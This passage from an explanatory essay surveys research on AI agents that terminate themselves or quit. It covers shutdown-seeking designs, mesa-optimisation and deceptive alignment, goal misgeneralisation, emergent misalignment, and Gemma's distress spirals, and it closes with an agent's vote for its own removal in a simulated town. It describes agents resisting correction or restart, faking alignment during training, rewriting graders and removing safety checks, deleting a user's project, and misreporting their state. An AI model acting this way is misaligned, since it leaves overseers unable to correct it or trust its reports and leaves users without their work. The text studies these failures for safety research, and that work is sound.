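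A late escape could be worse than an early one, because people might have used the agent for years and come to depend on it for essential services. They could replace it with an older, less capable system, but that might not help if the escape relied on a newly published discovery that the older system could also use. Conitzer therefore recommends obstacles that an agent either overcomes at once or never overcomes.

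These drawbacks might discourage companies from using the design. Thorstad argues that technical solutions developed for the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning they reduce what a model can do. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only to test how developers build AI, and then deploying agents with other goals. This would avoid much of the problem, but the deployed agents would no longer shut down when they became dangerous.

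### What developers do after a shutdown

If an agent shuts itself down, its developers will probably want to know why, fix the problem and try again. Goldstein and Robinson see this as an advantage, because a shutdown is a safe failure and designers learn from each one how to build a better environment for the next version.

Conitzer is more worried about how developers would respond. If they simply restarted the agent and strengthened the inner sandbox, they would remove the safety measure that had just worked. Competing companies might do this repeatedly, each accepting slightly more risk, until an agent could do harm but still could not reach the button. Even developers who studied each failure carefully might eventually miss an unexpected ability.

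The possibility of being restarted also affects what an agent wants to do before it shuts down. An agent that wants permanent shutdown has a reason to prevent a restart, and could do so by deleting its backups or harming the people who would restart it. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that an agent that wants only temporary shutdown might instead set up defences before switching off, so that nobody could permanently disable it in the meantime, especially if it had a secondary goal to return to.

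Developers might not be able to correct a badly designed shutdown goal either. Goldstein and Robinson accept that the agent may resist attempts to remove the goal, because without it the agent would be less likely to shut down. This is Omohundro's argument about goal protection applied to an agent that does not aim to survive.

### Whether training would produce the right goal

The case for these designs depends on the agent having the goal its designers intended. A model rewarded for pressing a shutdown button in training might learn to want the button press itself, or to shut down as many times as possible. It might also learn to press the button only in places that resemble its training environment.

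Gunter and colleagues examined mathematically whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will still do so in a slightly different one. Suppose that in the first environment, every strategy within 0.2 points of the best possible score shuts down in fewer than 10 steps on average. They proved that in a sufficiently similar environment, every strategy within 0.1 points of the best will shut down in fewer than 11 steps on average, provided the agent does not "play dead". An agent plays dead if it enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave, such as a pause from which it can wake itself. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state.

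This result is reassuring only for agents that pursue a known reward function almost perfectly. It does not apply if training has given the agent a different goal.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes one way that a reward intended to make an agent shut down could give it a reason to stay on. The agent has to take steps before it can shut down, such as approaching the button. People judging its behaviour may rate these steps highly because they lead to shutdown. If training treats those ratings as rewards in their own right, the agent can keep collecting them by never shutting down.

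Suppose an agent earns 100 points for shutting down and 1 point each time it approaches the button. It can step back and approach again, earning a point every two steps. Doing this forever is worth about 50 points with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so the agent shuts down, but about 500 points with a discount factor of 0.999, so it stays on. The two cases differ only in how much weight the agent gives to later rewards.

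Marklund and colleagues proved that even slight confusion between means and ends can have severe effects in a simple environment with three states. The agent must pass through an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step, to reach a state with a large reward. It then returns to a starting state that it usually takes a long time to leave. Suppose the large reward is 20 points and the agent has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the starting state at each step. Its best policy earns about 0.19 points per step on average. If training mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 point, the agent will stay there forever, appearing to earn 1 point per step while actually losing 1.

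Their discussion of shutdown is theoretical, but researchers have seen similar behaviour in a video game. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge with rewards learned from human judgements. To finish the level, which would have ended the game, the agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely, because it was rewarded for being close to success in itself.

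Designers could avoid this by rewarding only the shutdown, not the steps leading to it. But an agent that receives no reward until it succeeds usually learns more slowly, and one that rarely finds the button by chance might not learn to shut down at all.

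## The view that training can produce goals nobody chose

Developers choose the reward, but nobody chooses the goal, if any, that a model learns from it. A model trained to press a shutdown button may therefore learn a different goal, and the same could happen with any other task. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines a particularly worrying case, in which training produces a model that plans and acts to achieve an objective of its own.

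### How a model could acquire its own objective

Training is a kind of search that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its parameters, to improve the model's score. Hubinger and colleagues call this process the base optimiser and the score its base objective. The resulting model need not search for anything itself. For example, a designer looks for a bottle cap shape that will keep water in, but the cap itself has no aim. Hubinger and colleagues think the same is generally true of image classifiers.

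A maze-solving model, on the other hand, might consider several routes, predict where each one leads and choose the best by some standard represented inside it. Such a model is a mesa-optimiser, and the standard is its mesa-objective. Training shapes this standard only indirectly:

- The base optimiser selects the model whose behaviour scores highest on the base objective.
- The model selects the behaviour that scores highest on its mesa-objective.

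Two models with different mesa-objectives therefore get the same score if they behave alike in training. In Turner's maze, for example, the target was the only red object, so an agent that sought red objects would score the same as one that sought the target. This can happen even if the reward describes exactly what the developers want.

### When training favours a model that searches

Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so training a model on that game need not produce one that searches. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to become more useful as a model faces more varied situations, and they illustrate this with a toy calculation.

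They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend, and the model will face N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Building a model that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) bits. The rest of the budget goes on preparing the model for each situation in advance, so the total for each situation is

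(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose training has 1,000 bits, and giving the model 20 bits of search ability costs 200 of them:

| Kinds of situation | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 / 5 = 200 | 800 / 5 + 20 = 180 |
| 100 | 1,000 / 100 = 10 | 800 / 100 + 20 = 28 |

In this example, search becomes worthwhile once there are more than 10 kinds of situation. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation makes several questionable simplifications, but it explains why a general-purpose system might be more likely to search than a specialised one.

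Training may also favour search because search is compact. A short program that can solve any maze takes less space to store than a list of every turn through a long one, and training tends to produce simpler models. Memory also makes search more likely, because a model that can store intermediate results can search for longer. Penalising slow answers should discourage search.

Hubinger and colleagues did not think the systems of 2019 were dangerous mesa-optimisers. Today's language-model agents meet more of the conditions they gave for mesa-optimisation, since developers train them on a wide range of tasks and let them write out long reasoning, which works as a kind of memory. That makes internal search more plausible but doesn't show that it happens.

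### Goals that fit the training and fail later

A mesa-optimiser is pseudo-aligned if its goal agrees with the base objective in training but not everywhere else. Hubinger and colleagues give three examples that involve a cleaning robot:

| Type of pseudo-alignment | What the robot wants | Why it cleans in training | What it may do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect | To sweep dusty floors as often as possible | Sweeping leaves the floor clean | Scatter the dust and sweep it up again |
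| Instrumental | As much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner | The floor is the easiest source of dust | Vacuum the soil out of a plant pot |
| Suboptimality | As little stuff as possible in existence | It wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt | Stop cleaning once it learns the truth |

They also describe approximate alignment, in which the model's goal is nearly right but the model can't represent the base objective exactly.

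One reason to expect training to produce goals nobody chose is that many goals besides the intended one also fit the training. Another is that a substitute goal can save a lot of calculation. A child who cared only about passing on their genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces their chance of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain gets the same result with far less calculation.

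More varied training should rule out more of the wrong goals, but it may also produce deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it expects its developers to change it if it doesn't. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, developers want an agent to reach corner A of a grid, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The agent will make five attempts, and training can change its goal after either of the first two but not later. If it goes to B on the first attempt, training gives it the goal of reaching A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two attempts, it keeps its goal and can reach B on the other three.

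An agent would do this only if it cared about what happened after training updates, knew roughly what training was selecting for, and expected the threat of modification to end. Once it behaved perfectly in training, further training would do little to correct its goal.

### Whether such a goal could be empty

Training removes goals that lower the training score, but not goals that score well in training and become empty or destructive in other situations. The cases below are inferences from Hubinger and colleagues' argument, not experimental findings.

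Suppose developers train an AI agent to handle customer complaints in a simulation where the only way to empty the queue is to answer them. A model whose goal is to empty the queue will score as well as one whose goal is to help customers. If the company then lets the first model delete complaints, it can empty the queue without helping anyone.

A self-terminating goal could arise in a similar way. If each simulated run ends only when the agent has answered the last complaint, a model whose goal is to end the run will work as hard as any other until it first gets access to an exit command, and then it will quit. Developers could catch this goal quite easily by including an exit command in training, because a model that used it early would score badly.

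A goal of permanent shutdown would be harder to detect than a goal of ending only the current run. A model with the shorter-term goal gains nothing by waiting, so it should quit at the first opportunity. A model with the goal of permanent shutdown would have a reason to work normally until it could prevent a restart, because if it quit during training, developers would probably modify it and restart it.

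A robot with the goal of minimizing how much stuff exists would presumably aim to destroy itself too. It might do so last, since it would be useful for destroying everything else.

These examples show that training could produce empty or self-terminating goals, not that it often would. Training favours simple goals. These include "the queue is empty", but also "sweep dusty floors", which would keep a robot busy indefinitely.

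### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of a learned goal that differs from the intended one. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and collects a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching it earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points.

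The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Reaching the end is a degenerate goal in these levels under the earlier working definition, because the agent can do it without collecting the coin.

More varied training largely solved the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. When Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another agent learned to seek the coin by training further on the new levels, without rewards there.

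CoinRun also shows how training can rule out a goal of self-termination. Touching lava or a monster ended the level without a reward, so an agent that aimed only to end the level would have scored badly. Training would have removed that goal, but not the goal of reaching the right-hand end, which scored well.

Langosco and colleagues wanted to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. They say that an agent's goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little reward in a new setting, and assuming that it pursues a goal predicts its moves better than assuming that it follows a fixed rule. They tested this on artificial paths through a grid. A path that led reliably to the goal's old location had a 99.99 per cent probability of coming from a goal-seeking agent. The probability was about 7 per cent for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes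 impractical for large systems.

Even the CoinRun agent did not have one consistent goal. One part of it predicted future reward, and another chose its moves. The first part had learned to predict the most reward when the agent stood against the end wall, and the coin had no noticeable effect on its predictions. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, because the part that chose its moves had learned to go right rather than to stay at the wall.

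Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. The network was small and had no memory, and a habit of moving right while avoiding obstacles would explain its behaviour without any search. The experiment shows that a correct reward can produce competent behaviour aimed at the wrong place, but not that the agent valued that place for its own sake.

In their keys-and-boxes experiment, described earlier, the game displayed the collected keys in a corner of the screen. The agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these keys again, leaving the last boxes unopened. This looks more like an agent stuck on an empty goal, although it could equally be a simple attraction to anything that looks like a key.

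### When a narrow lesson changes a model broadly

Language models can change in ways that go well beyond what their training covers. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that such a model may then praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. They found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

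Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the effect in many other settings. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Each set of wrong answers made the model misaligned on unrelated questions, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When the model trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones.

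They also rewarded a reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, for giving wrong answers. Although it received only scores, with no example answers to copy, it too became broadly misaligned in many of the tests. Its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, sometimes referred to playing a "bad boy" character.

Wang and colleagues think that models learn many characters, or personas, from pretraining text, and that some of these are malicious. In their view, training a model to give bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with those characters' other habits. To test this, the researchers looked for patterns in GPT-4o's internal activity that became stronger after the training. One of these patterns normally responded to offensive speech from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while weakening it reduced the misalignment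 in the retrained versions.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in four openly available models. Strengthening individual patterns produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

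Nadaf tested whether the pattern exists before the harmful training. He had a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, process the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. He then trained the model on harmful data while blocking this difference. Blocking it reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the difference to the model without the harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity before the narrow training also helped to predict how well aligned its later answers would be.

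These results fit a change of character better than a change of final goal. Praising a dictator and suggesting a bank robbery have no obvious common purpose. The type of misbehaviour also depended on the training data. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice.

The tests also provide very little evidence about self-termination. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. A model that no longer pursued its tasks and politely refused every question would have passed.

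### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

Few developers would deliberately train a product on dangerous advice, but many train models on programming tasks where the models can cheat. Training on milder forms of cheating led a model in Anthropic's tampering experiment, described earlier, to occasionally rewrite the code that scored it. Wang and colleagues looked for effects on behaviour less closely related to the cheating.

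A version of o3-mini learned to cheat on programming tests because the grading program did not detect when the model changed the tests. By the end of training, it cheated about 80 per cent of the time. A version with a stricter grader almost never tried to cheat. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of similar cheating.

None of these models gave a misaligned answer in the main test. But the cheating versions were more likely to claim results that would have required tools they did not have, and to remove safety checks when this would make a system more efficient. GPT-4o also became more likely to invent facts about events after its training data ended, though o3-mini did not.

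Cheating therefore seems to spread, but here it spread mainly to other kinds of dishonesty and corner-cutting. A general habit of making work look successful would explain most of the results. A final goal of getting a high score would also explain them, if the models acted as though they could earn reward in these tests, which they could not. Giving the models Turner's choice between reward and task would help tell these explanations apart.

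Telling a model during training that it may cheat can limit the effect. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested models on number puzzles where they could rewrite the program that checked their answers. During training, the researchers added a note to each puzzle describing this loophole, and two small models exploited it almost every time. When the researchers removed the note, the cheating almost disappeared. The models had apparently learned to cheat only when told about the loophole.

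The technique called inoculation prompting can leave the unwanted behaviour in place. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a model on insecure code while telling it that it was a malicious assistant. The trained model behaved well by default, but telling it that it was evil easily brought the misalignment back. Even telling it to write secure code brought some of the misalignment back, so an agent that behaves well in general tests might still misbehave when a task resembles its training.

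### How easily the changes can be reversed

If a model had acquired a new final goal and acted to protect it, a little more training should not easily remove the resulting behaviour. Emergent misalignment has often been easy to remove. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, which left 0.1 per cent of its answers misaligned. The same amount of training on correct health advice left 0.5 per cent, although the rates of some other kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to normal even after longer training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested many combinations of harmful and corrective data on three openly available models, and most of the corrective datasets left little misalignment.

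Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) urge caution about such results in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again. They tested only one model, the same one that Nadaf used, so differences in length may not explain GPT-4o's recovery. Still, their findings suggest that researchers should check their data for superficial differences before concluding that they have repaired a model.

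Nadaf's method of blocking the harmful pattern during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. This matters little when that behaviour is bad advice, but it might also prevent a developer from teaching a useful skill with partly flawed data.

### Objections

Most of these experiments trained models on thousands of consistently bad answers written by language models. These are clearer examples of bad behaviour than most developers would use by accident. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mistakes made by people, fewer than 1 per cent of answers were misaligned in the versions of the model that remained coherent. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that only one of six models trained on equal amounts of harmful examples and ordinary chat became significantly misaligned, in about 18 per cent of its answers.

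But the proportion of bad data that causes harm varies. Training GPT-4o on health answers had an effect when a quarter of them were subtly wrong, while training it on code had only a mild effect when three-quarters of the code was insecure. A company that trains a model on tasks nobody can check properly could reward many bad answers without knowing it.

The basic result is also less consistent than it first appeared. When Nadaf trained his model on Betley and colleagues' data, it gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on the insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time after training on the same code presented as teaching material. This reverses the original finding. A more sensitive measurement showed that the first training step on the insecure version did push the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers, but the difference was too small to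 show up in what the model wrote.

A more basic objection is that language models may not contain the kind of search that Hubinger and colleagues describe. They concede that they assume search will lead to coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. Ngo and colleagues define planning more broadly, without requiring explicit search, and they too regard it as an open question how far existing systems plan towards internally represented goals.

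Proponents of this view cite some evidence of planning in simpler systems. An agent trained to play a capture-the-flag video game had individual neurons that responded when an opponent took its flag. In another experiment, networks with no built-in planner behaved as if they planned, and could solve harder problems than those in their training. But a system can plan without having a permanent final goal. For example, a language-model agent might plan carefully towards whatever its user requested, then towards something different in its next job.

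A model may also have no single objective. If two parts of a small game-playing agent can learn different substitutes for the goal of reaching a coin, a large language model could easily contain many competing tendencies. This weakens the case for deceptive alignment, which requires an agent to pursue one hidden aim consistently over a long period. It is less reassuring about self-termination, because such an agent might quit halfway through a job when one tendency briefly won out, even if it would have finished the same job on another day.

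## The view that present failures are breakdowns and not goals

A model with many competing tendencies might fail without pursuing any goal. If most failures are like this, current cases that look like self-termination are accidents, and we can learn little from them about agents that plan to stop.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, called this the hot mess theory. He hypothesizes that smarter agents tend to behave less coherently. Pursuing only one well-defined goal is a very tight constraint, and he expects it to become harder to satisfy as systems become more intelligent and therefore more complex.

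His first evidence was a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent the first group judged something to be, the less coherent the second group tended to judge it. But the second group may have been judging how simple something's goal is, not how well it pursues that goal. A thermostat looks more coherent than Google because it has only one thing to do. Jakub adds in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that coherence matters less than how much influence a system has on its surroundings.

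### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, gave a model the same task many times and asked how much of its error was the same each time. The part that repeats is bias, and the part that changes from run to run is variance:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

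Suppose a company wants an agent to order 100 boxes of paper, and runs each of three agents four times:

| Boxes ordered | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 120, 120, 120 | 120 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0% |
| 80, 120, 80, 120 | 100 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 100% |
| 100, 140, 100, 140 | 120 | 400 | 400 | 800 | 50% |

The agent in the top row behaves as if it wanted too much paper. The agent below it makes equally large errors, but in no consistent direction.

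Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, real software bugs, and questions about the model's attitudes, such as whether it wanted to survive. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for software they compared which tests the model's code passed.

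The clearest result was that models became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions, meaning that a larger share of their error came from variance. Longer tasks might produce more scattered mistakes simply because they are harder, so the researchers compared answers to the same question. They split each question's answers at the median length, and the longer half was much more incoherent even though it was about as accurate.

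Still, unusually long reasoning may be a symptom of incoherence and not its cause, because a model that is already confused may think for longer. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In another experiment, small networks were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

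Averaging several answers reduces variance but does not change bias. If bias² is 1 and variance is 3, incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 75 per cent. Averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 0.75 and the incoherence to about 43 per cent. This works for exam questions, but an agent usually can't average several attempts at an action it can't undo, such as deleting a database.

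Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Whether the measurements support that conclusion

The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. It gives the share of a model's errors that are scattered, not the number of errors. A superhuman system that almost never erred could score as highly incoherent if its errors were scattered, while a broken program that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The essay also argues that the networks in the step-by-step experiment were biased because they lacked ability, which is very different from having a wrong goal.

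A representative of the research team accepted part of this in a reply beneath the essay. The representative suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence".

The measure is especially awkward for self-termination. If an agent should always finish, and a run scores 1 when it quits and 0 when it finishes, then quitting in a fraction p of runs gives an error of p and a bias² of p². The variance is therefore p(1 − p) and the incoherence is 1 − p. An agent that quits in 5 per cent of runs is 95 per cent incoherent, whatever its reasons. It might quit every time its first attempt fails, which might happen in 5 per cent of runs, and this consistent policy would still count as noise under the formula.

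A defender of the paper in the same discussion makes a better argument for its relevance. If models became very good at planning before they learned the right goal, their failures should be consistent, because a good planner with a wrong goal would keep pursuing it. So scattered failures are some evidence against this possibility. The essay's author replies that a deceptive model, such as the one in Hubinger and colleagues' grid example, would also look harmless and perhaps scattered while anyone was measuring it.

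The experiments also left out faulty rewards, one of the main ways a degenerate goal could arise. Hägele and colleagues believe that the rewards in their tasks had no serious faults. They warn that where the reward is faulty, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve, and they consider research on reward hacking more important because of their findings. So the paper gives some support to the idea that today's models often fail at random, but hardly any to the idea that a model rewarded for the wrong thing would fail at random too.

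### Loops, roles and goals

We can learn more about self-termination by asking what kept particular breakdowns going. A language model continues the text in its context, including its own earlier output. If the last ten sentences are apologies, another apology becomes more likely, and the model can get stuck in a loop. Clearing the text should end the loop.

A model might instead be playing a role it learned from its training text, such as a programmer in despair. Wang and colleagues' work on personas makes this plausible. If the model is playing a role, its behavior should change when the instructions describe a different character, and the role could lead to dramatic actions as well as dramatic words.

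A model could also take on a despairing role and then loop within it. But neither the role nor the loop would explain an agent that tried to stop from many starting points, even when its work was going well, which is how an agent with a final goal of stopping should behave.

### Gemini's self-reproach

In mid-2025, Google's Gemini models began to attract attention for berating themselves when they could not solve a problem. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) cites press reports from that August of "I am a failure" messages and of Gemini deleting an entire project after an apparent crisis of self-worth. It also mentions reports of attempted self-termination. Google blamed a looping bug, which it said affected less than 1 per cent of Gemini's traffic.

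Getting stuck in a loop explains why a model would repeat the same insult to itself many times, but not why it repeated insults instead of, say, a line of code, or why it deleted a project, which is a new action. The idea that the model is playing a role fits these details better. People who write about their failures online often call themselves idiots and threaten to scrap everything, and a model that has just failed at the same bug twenty times is in the situation they describe.

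Nothing in these reports suggests that deletion was a goal. The deletions followed repeated failure, and an agent that wanted to destroy the project for its own sake could have done so at the start. But press reports of striking conversations are poor evidence about causes, because people share the worst examples and nobody outside Google can examine how Gemini was trained.

### Gemma under repeated rejection

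Soligo and colleagues tested Gemma (Google's openly available models), Gemini and models from five other families for the same behaviour under controlled conditions. They gave each model a task and kept telling it that its answer was wrong. Many of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution. Others were ordinary questions, such as what the capital of France is, or requests taken from real conversations. The rejections were mostly neutral, though some were sarcastic or insulting.

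The researchers collected 4,000 responses from each of nine models. Claude Sonnet 4 rated each response for frustration from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counted as high distress. A second model also rated 260 of the responses, and 78 per cent of its ratings were within one point of Claude's.

Rates of high distress differed greatly between model families. In eight-turn conversations, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model reached high distress more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average rating rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. In the most extreme cases, it wrote that it was breaking down, or produced broken sentences followed by rows of crying faces. Gemini 2.5 Flash criticised itself at length but stayed coherent.

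To find out where the behaviour came from, the researchers compared Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models before and after post-training. Models do not reliably answer questions before post-training, so the researchers gave every model the beginning of a response to complete. They took these beginnings from distressed Gemma responses, but reworded them so that Gemma would not have the advantage of continuing its own style.

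The three families were fairly similar before post-training. Afterwards, Gemma expressed more distress, while Qwen and OLMo expressed less. When the opening was still neutral, Gemma reached high distress in 2 per cent of continuations before post-training and 6 per cent after it. The post-trained Qwen and OLMo models never did. Something in Gemma's post-training seems to have strengthened a tendency that all three families had learned from their pretraining text. Soligo and colleagues could not identify it because Google has not published the details.

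### Fixing Gemma

Reassurance only partly reduced Gemma's distress. When researchers told it that it was naturally calm and that proving a puzzle impossible counted as a win, its average distress rating on three-turn puzzles fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5 per cent of its responses still showed high distress. Training it to imitate 650 calm responses did not reduce the distress, and one version slightly increased it.

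Direct preference optimisation worked. This method trains a model on pairs of answers, making the better one more probable relative to the worse. The researchers used just 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated answer to the same number puzzle. The share of responses showing high distress fell from 35 per cent to 0.3 per cent, including on ordinary questions that the training had not covered. The model did no worse on tests of mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding, so it had not simply learned to give up on hard problems.

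The training did not teach the model to recover. When the researchers started it near the end of a severely distressed response, 38 per cent of its continuations still showed high distress. That rate was lower than the original Gemma's but about the same as that of the version without post-training. No model they tested recovered consistently from such a start.

Even models that almost never became distressed on their own tended to continue in a distressed tone once the text in front of them was desperate enough. Gemma's post-training seems to have made it unusually likely to start a spiral, which then kept itself going. So the loop that Google described may be real but only part of the explanation.

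So little training removed the behaviour that there is no sign here of the model protecting a goal. But Soligo and colleagues did not design the test to find one. They measured what the models wrote, and gave them nothing to delete and no way to quit, so a model that wrote "I give up" still had to answer the next message.

Soligo and colleagues also worry that training against distressed language could teach a model to hide an internal state that still affects its actions. They found evidence against this in Gemma. Training only a group of middle layers worked nearly as well as training all the layers, while training only the later layers, which are closer to the final wording, did not. Internal signs of negative emotion also fell, even when the model was processing highly frustrated text. Soligo and colleagues are less confident about more capable models, which might be better at controlling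 what they show.

More capable models might also act on such a state more effectively. Gemini Flash sometimes told the user that it would stop trying and would not respond to messages saying "wrong". That refusal is closer to a decision than Gemma's broken sentences are. If distress became a consistent reason for an agent to quit, its origin as a loop would matter little to the user, because the agent would still abandon the job.

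### The agent that voted for its own removal

The case that people most often describe as an AI suicide comes from a simulated town. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a post that the company published in May 2026, describes five copies of the town, each with ten agents that ran for 15 days. The agents had jobs, diaries and relationships, and could pass laws by a 70 per cent vote. They had to earn credits to recharge their energy, and died if it ran out. Four towns used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four:

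| Town | Agents alive at the end | Recorded crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

According to Emergence AI, an agent named Mira cast the decisive vote for its own removal after the town's government and its own relationships had broken down. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

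Later reports disagree about which model was responsible. The OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, refers to agents based on models such as Gemini and Grok. The newsletter writer aigovernancelead, in *Emergence World*, places Mira in the Gemini-only town. According to the technical paper by Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), *Emergence World*, every town had an agent named Mira. It ran on Gemini 3 Flash in both the mixed town and the Gemini-only one, so that was the model responsible in either case. All ten agents survived in the Gemini-only town, so the removal must have happened in the mixed one, if it belongs to the runs that the company chose to report.

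Sources also disagree about the law. ThePrint quotes The Guardian's report that other agents were so concerned about behaviour in the town that they had drafted an "agent removal act". *AI Bots Placed In Virtual Town For 2 Weeks Go Apesh\*t* claims that Mira hallucinated it.

The power to remove an agent was real. Akkil and colleagues list removal by vote among the ways an agent can die, and a separate administrative program carries out any removal proposal that passes. A rule Mira had only imagined would not have switched anything off. The agents did invent the act in the sense that legislators invent a law, which may explain why the two accounts differ. Mira could still have misunderstood what the act required.

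Ending Mira's operation also required votes from others, since a proposal needed seven votes in a full town of ten. Emergence AI describes Mira as "voluntarily participating in its own termination", which is more accurate than the headlines about self-deletion.

### Whether Mira was the first

*This AI Society Collapsed in 4 Days*, a post on a software vendor's blog, calls this the first recorded case of an AI agent choosing to terminate itself to escape its environment. Emergence AI claims only that the case is a milestone for research on groups of agents.

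The stronger claim fails if self-termination has its usual meaning in this field. The Road Runner agents lost lives on purpose in 2017, and imitation-learning agents ended their episodes early in 2018. Among language models, the press reported Gemini's apparent attempts at self-termination the year before Mira's vote. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which agents run a simulated vending business, a model tried to close the business down. Mira may have been the first agent to vote for its own permanent removal from a simulated society and write down a reason, but that is a much narrower claim.

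### What Mira's vote shows

If we take the diary at face value, Mira wanted to preserve its coherence and saw removal as the way to do that, not as an end in itself. Similarly, the AI system in Miller and colleagues' story considers destroying itself to protect its present goal.

But statements by agents in these towns were often unreliable. Akkil and colleagues checked what the agents said against their credit records and, in four of the five towns, confirmed cases of an agent begging for help while it still had unspent credits. The Grok town's Mira announced that it was dying when it had about 15 credits and had not tried to recharge. An agent's account of its death, or of its reasons for dying, could easily be role-play.

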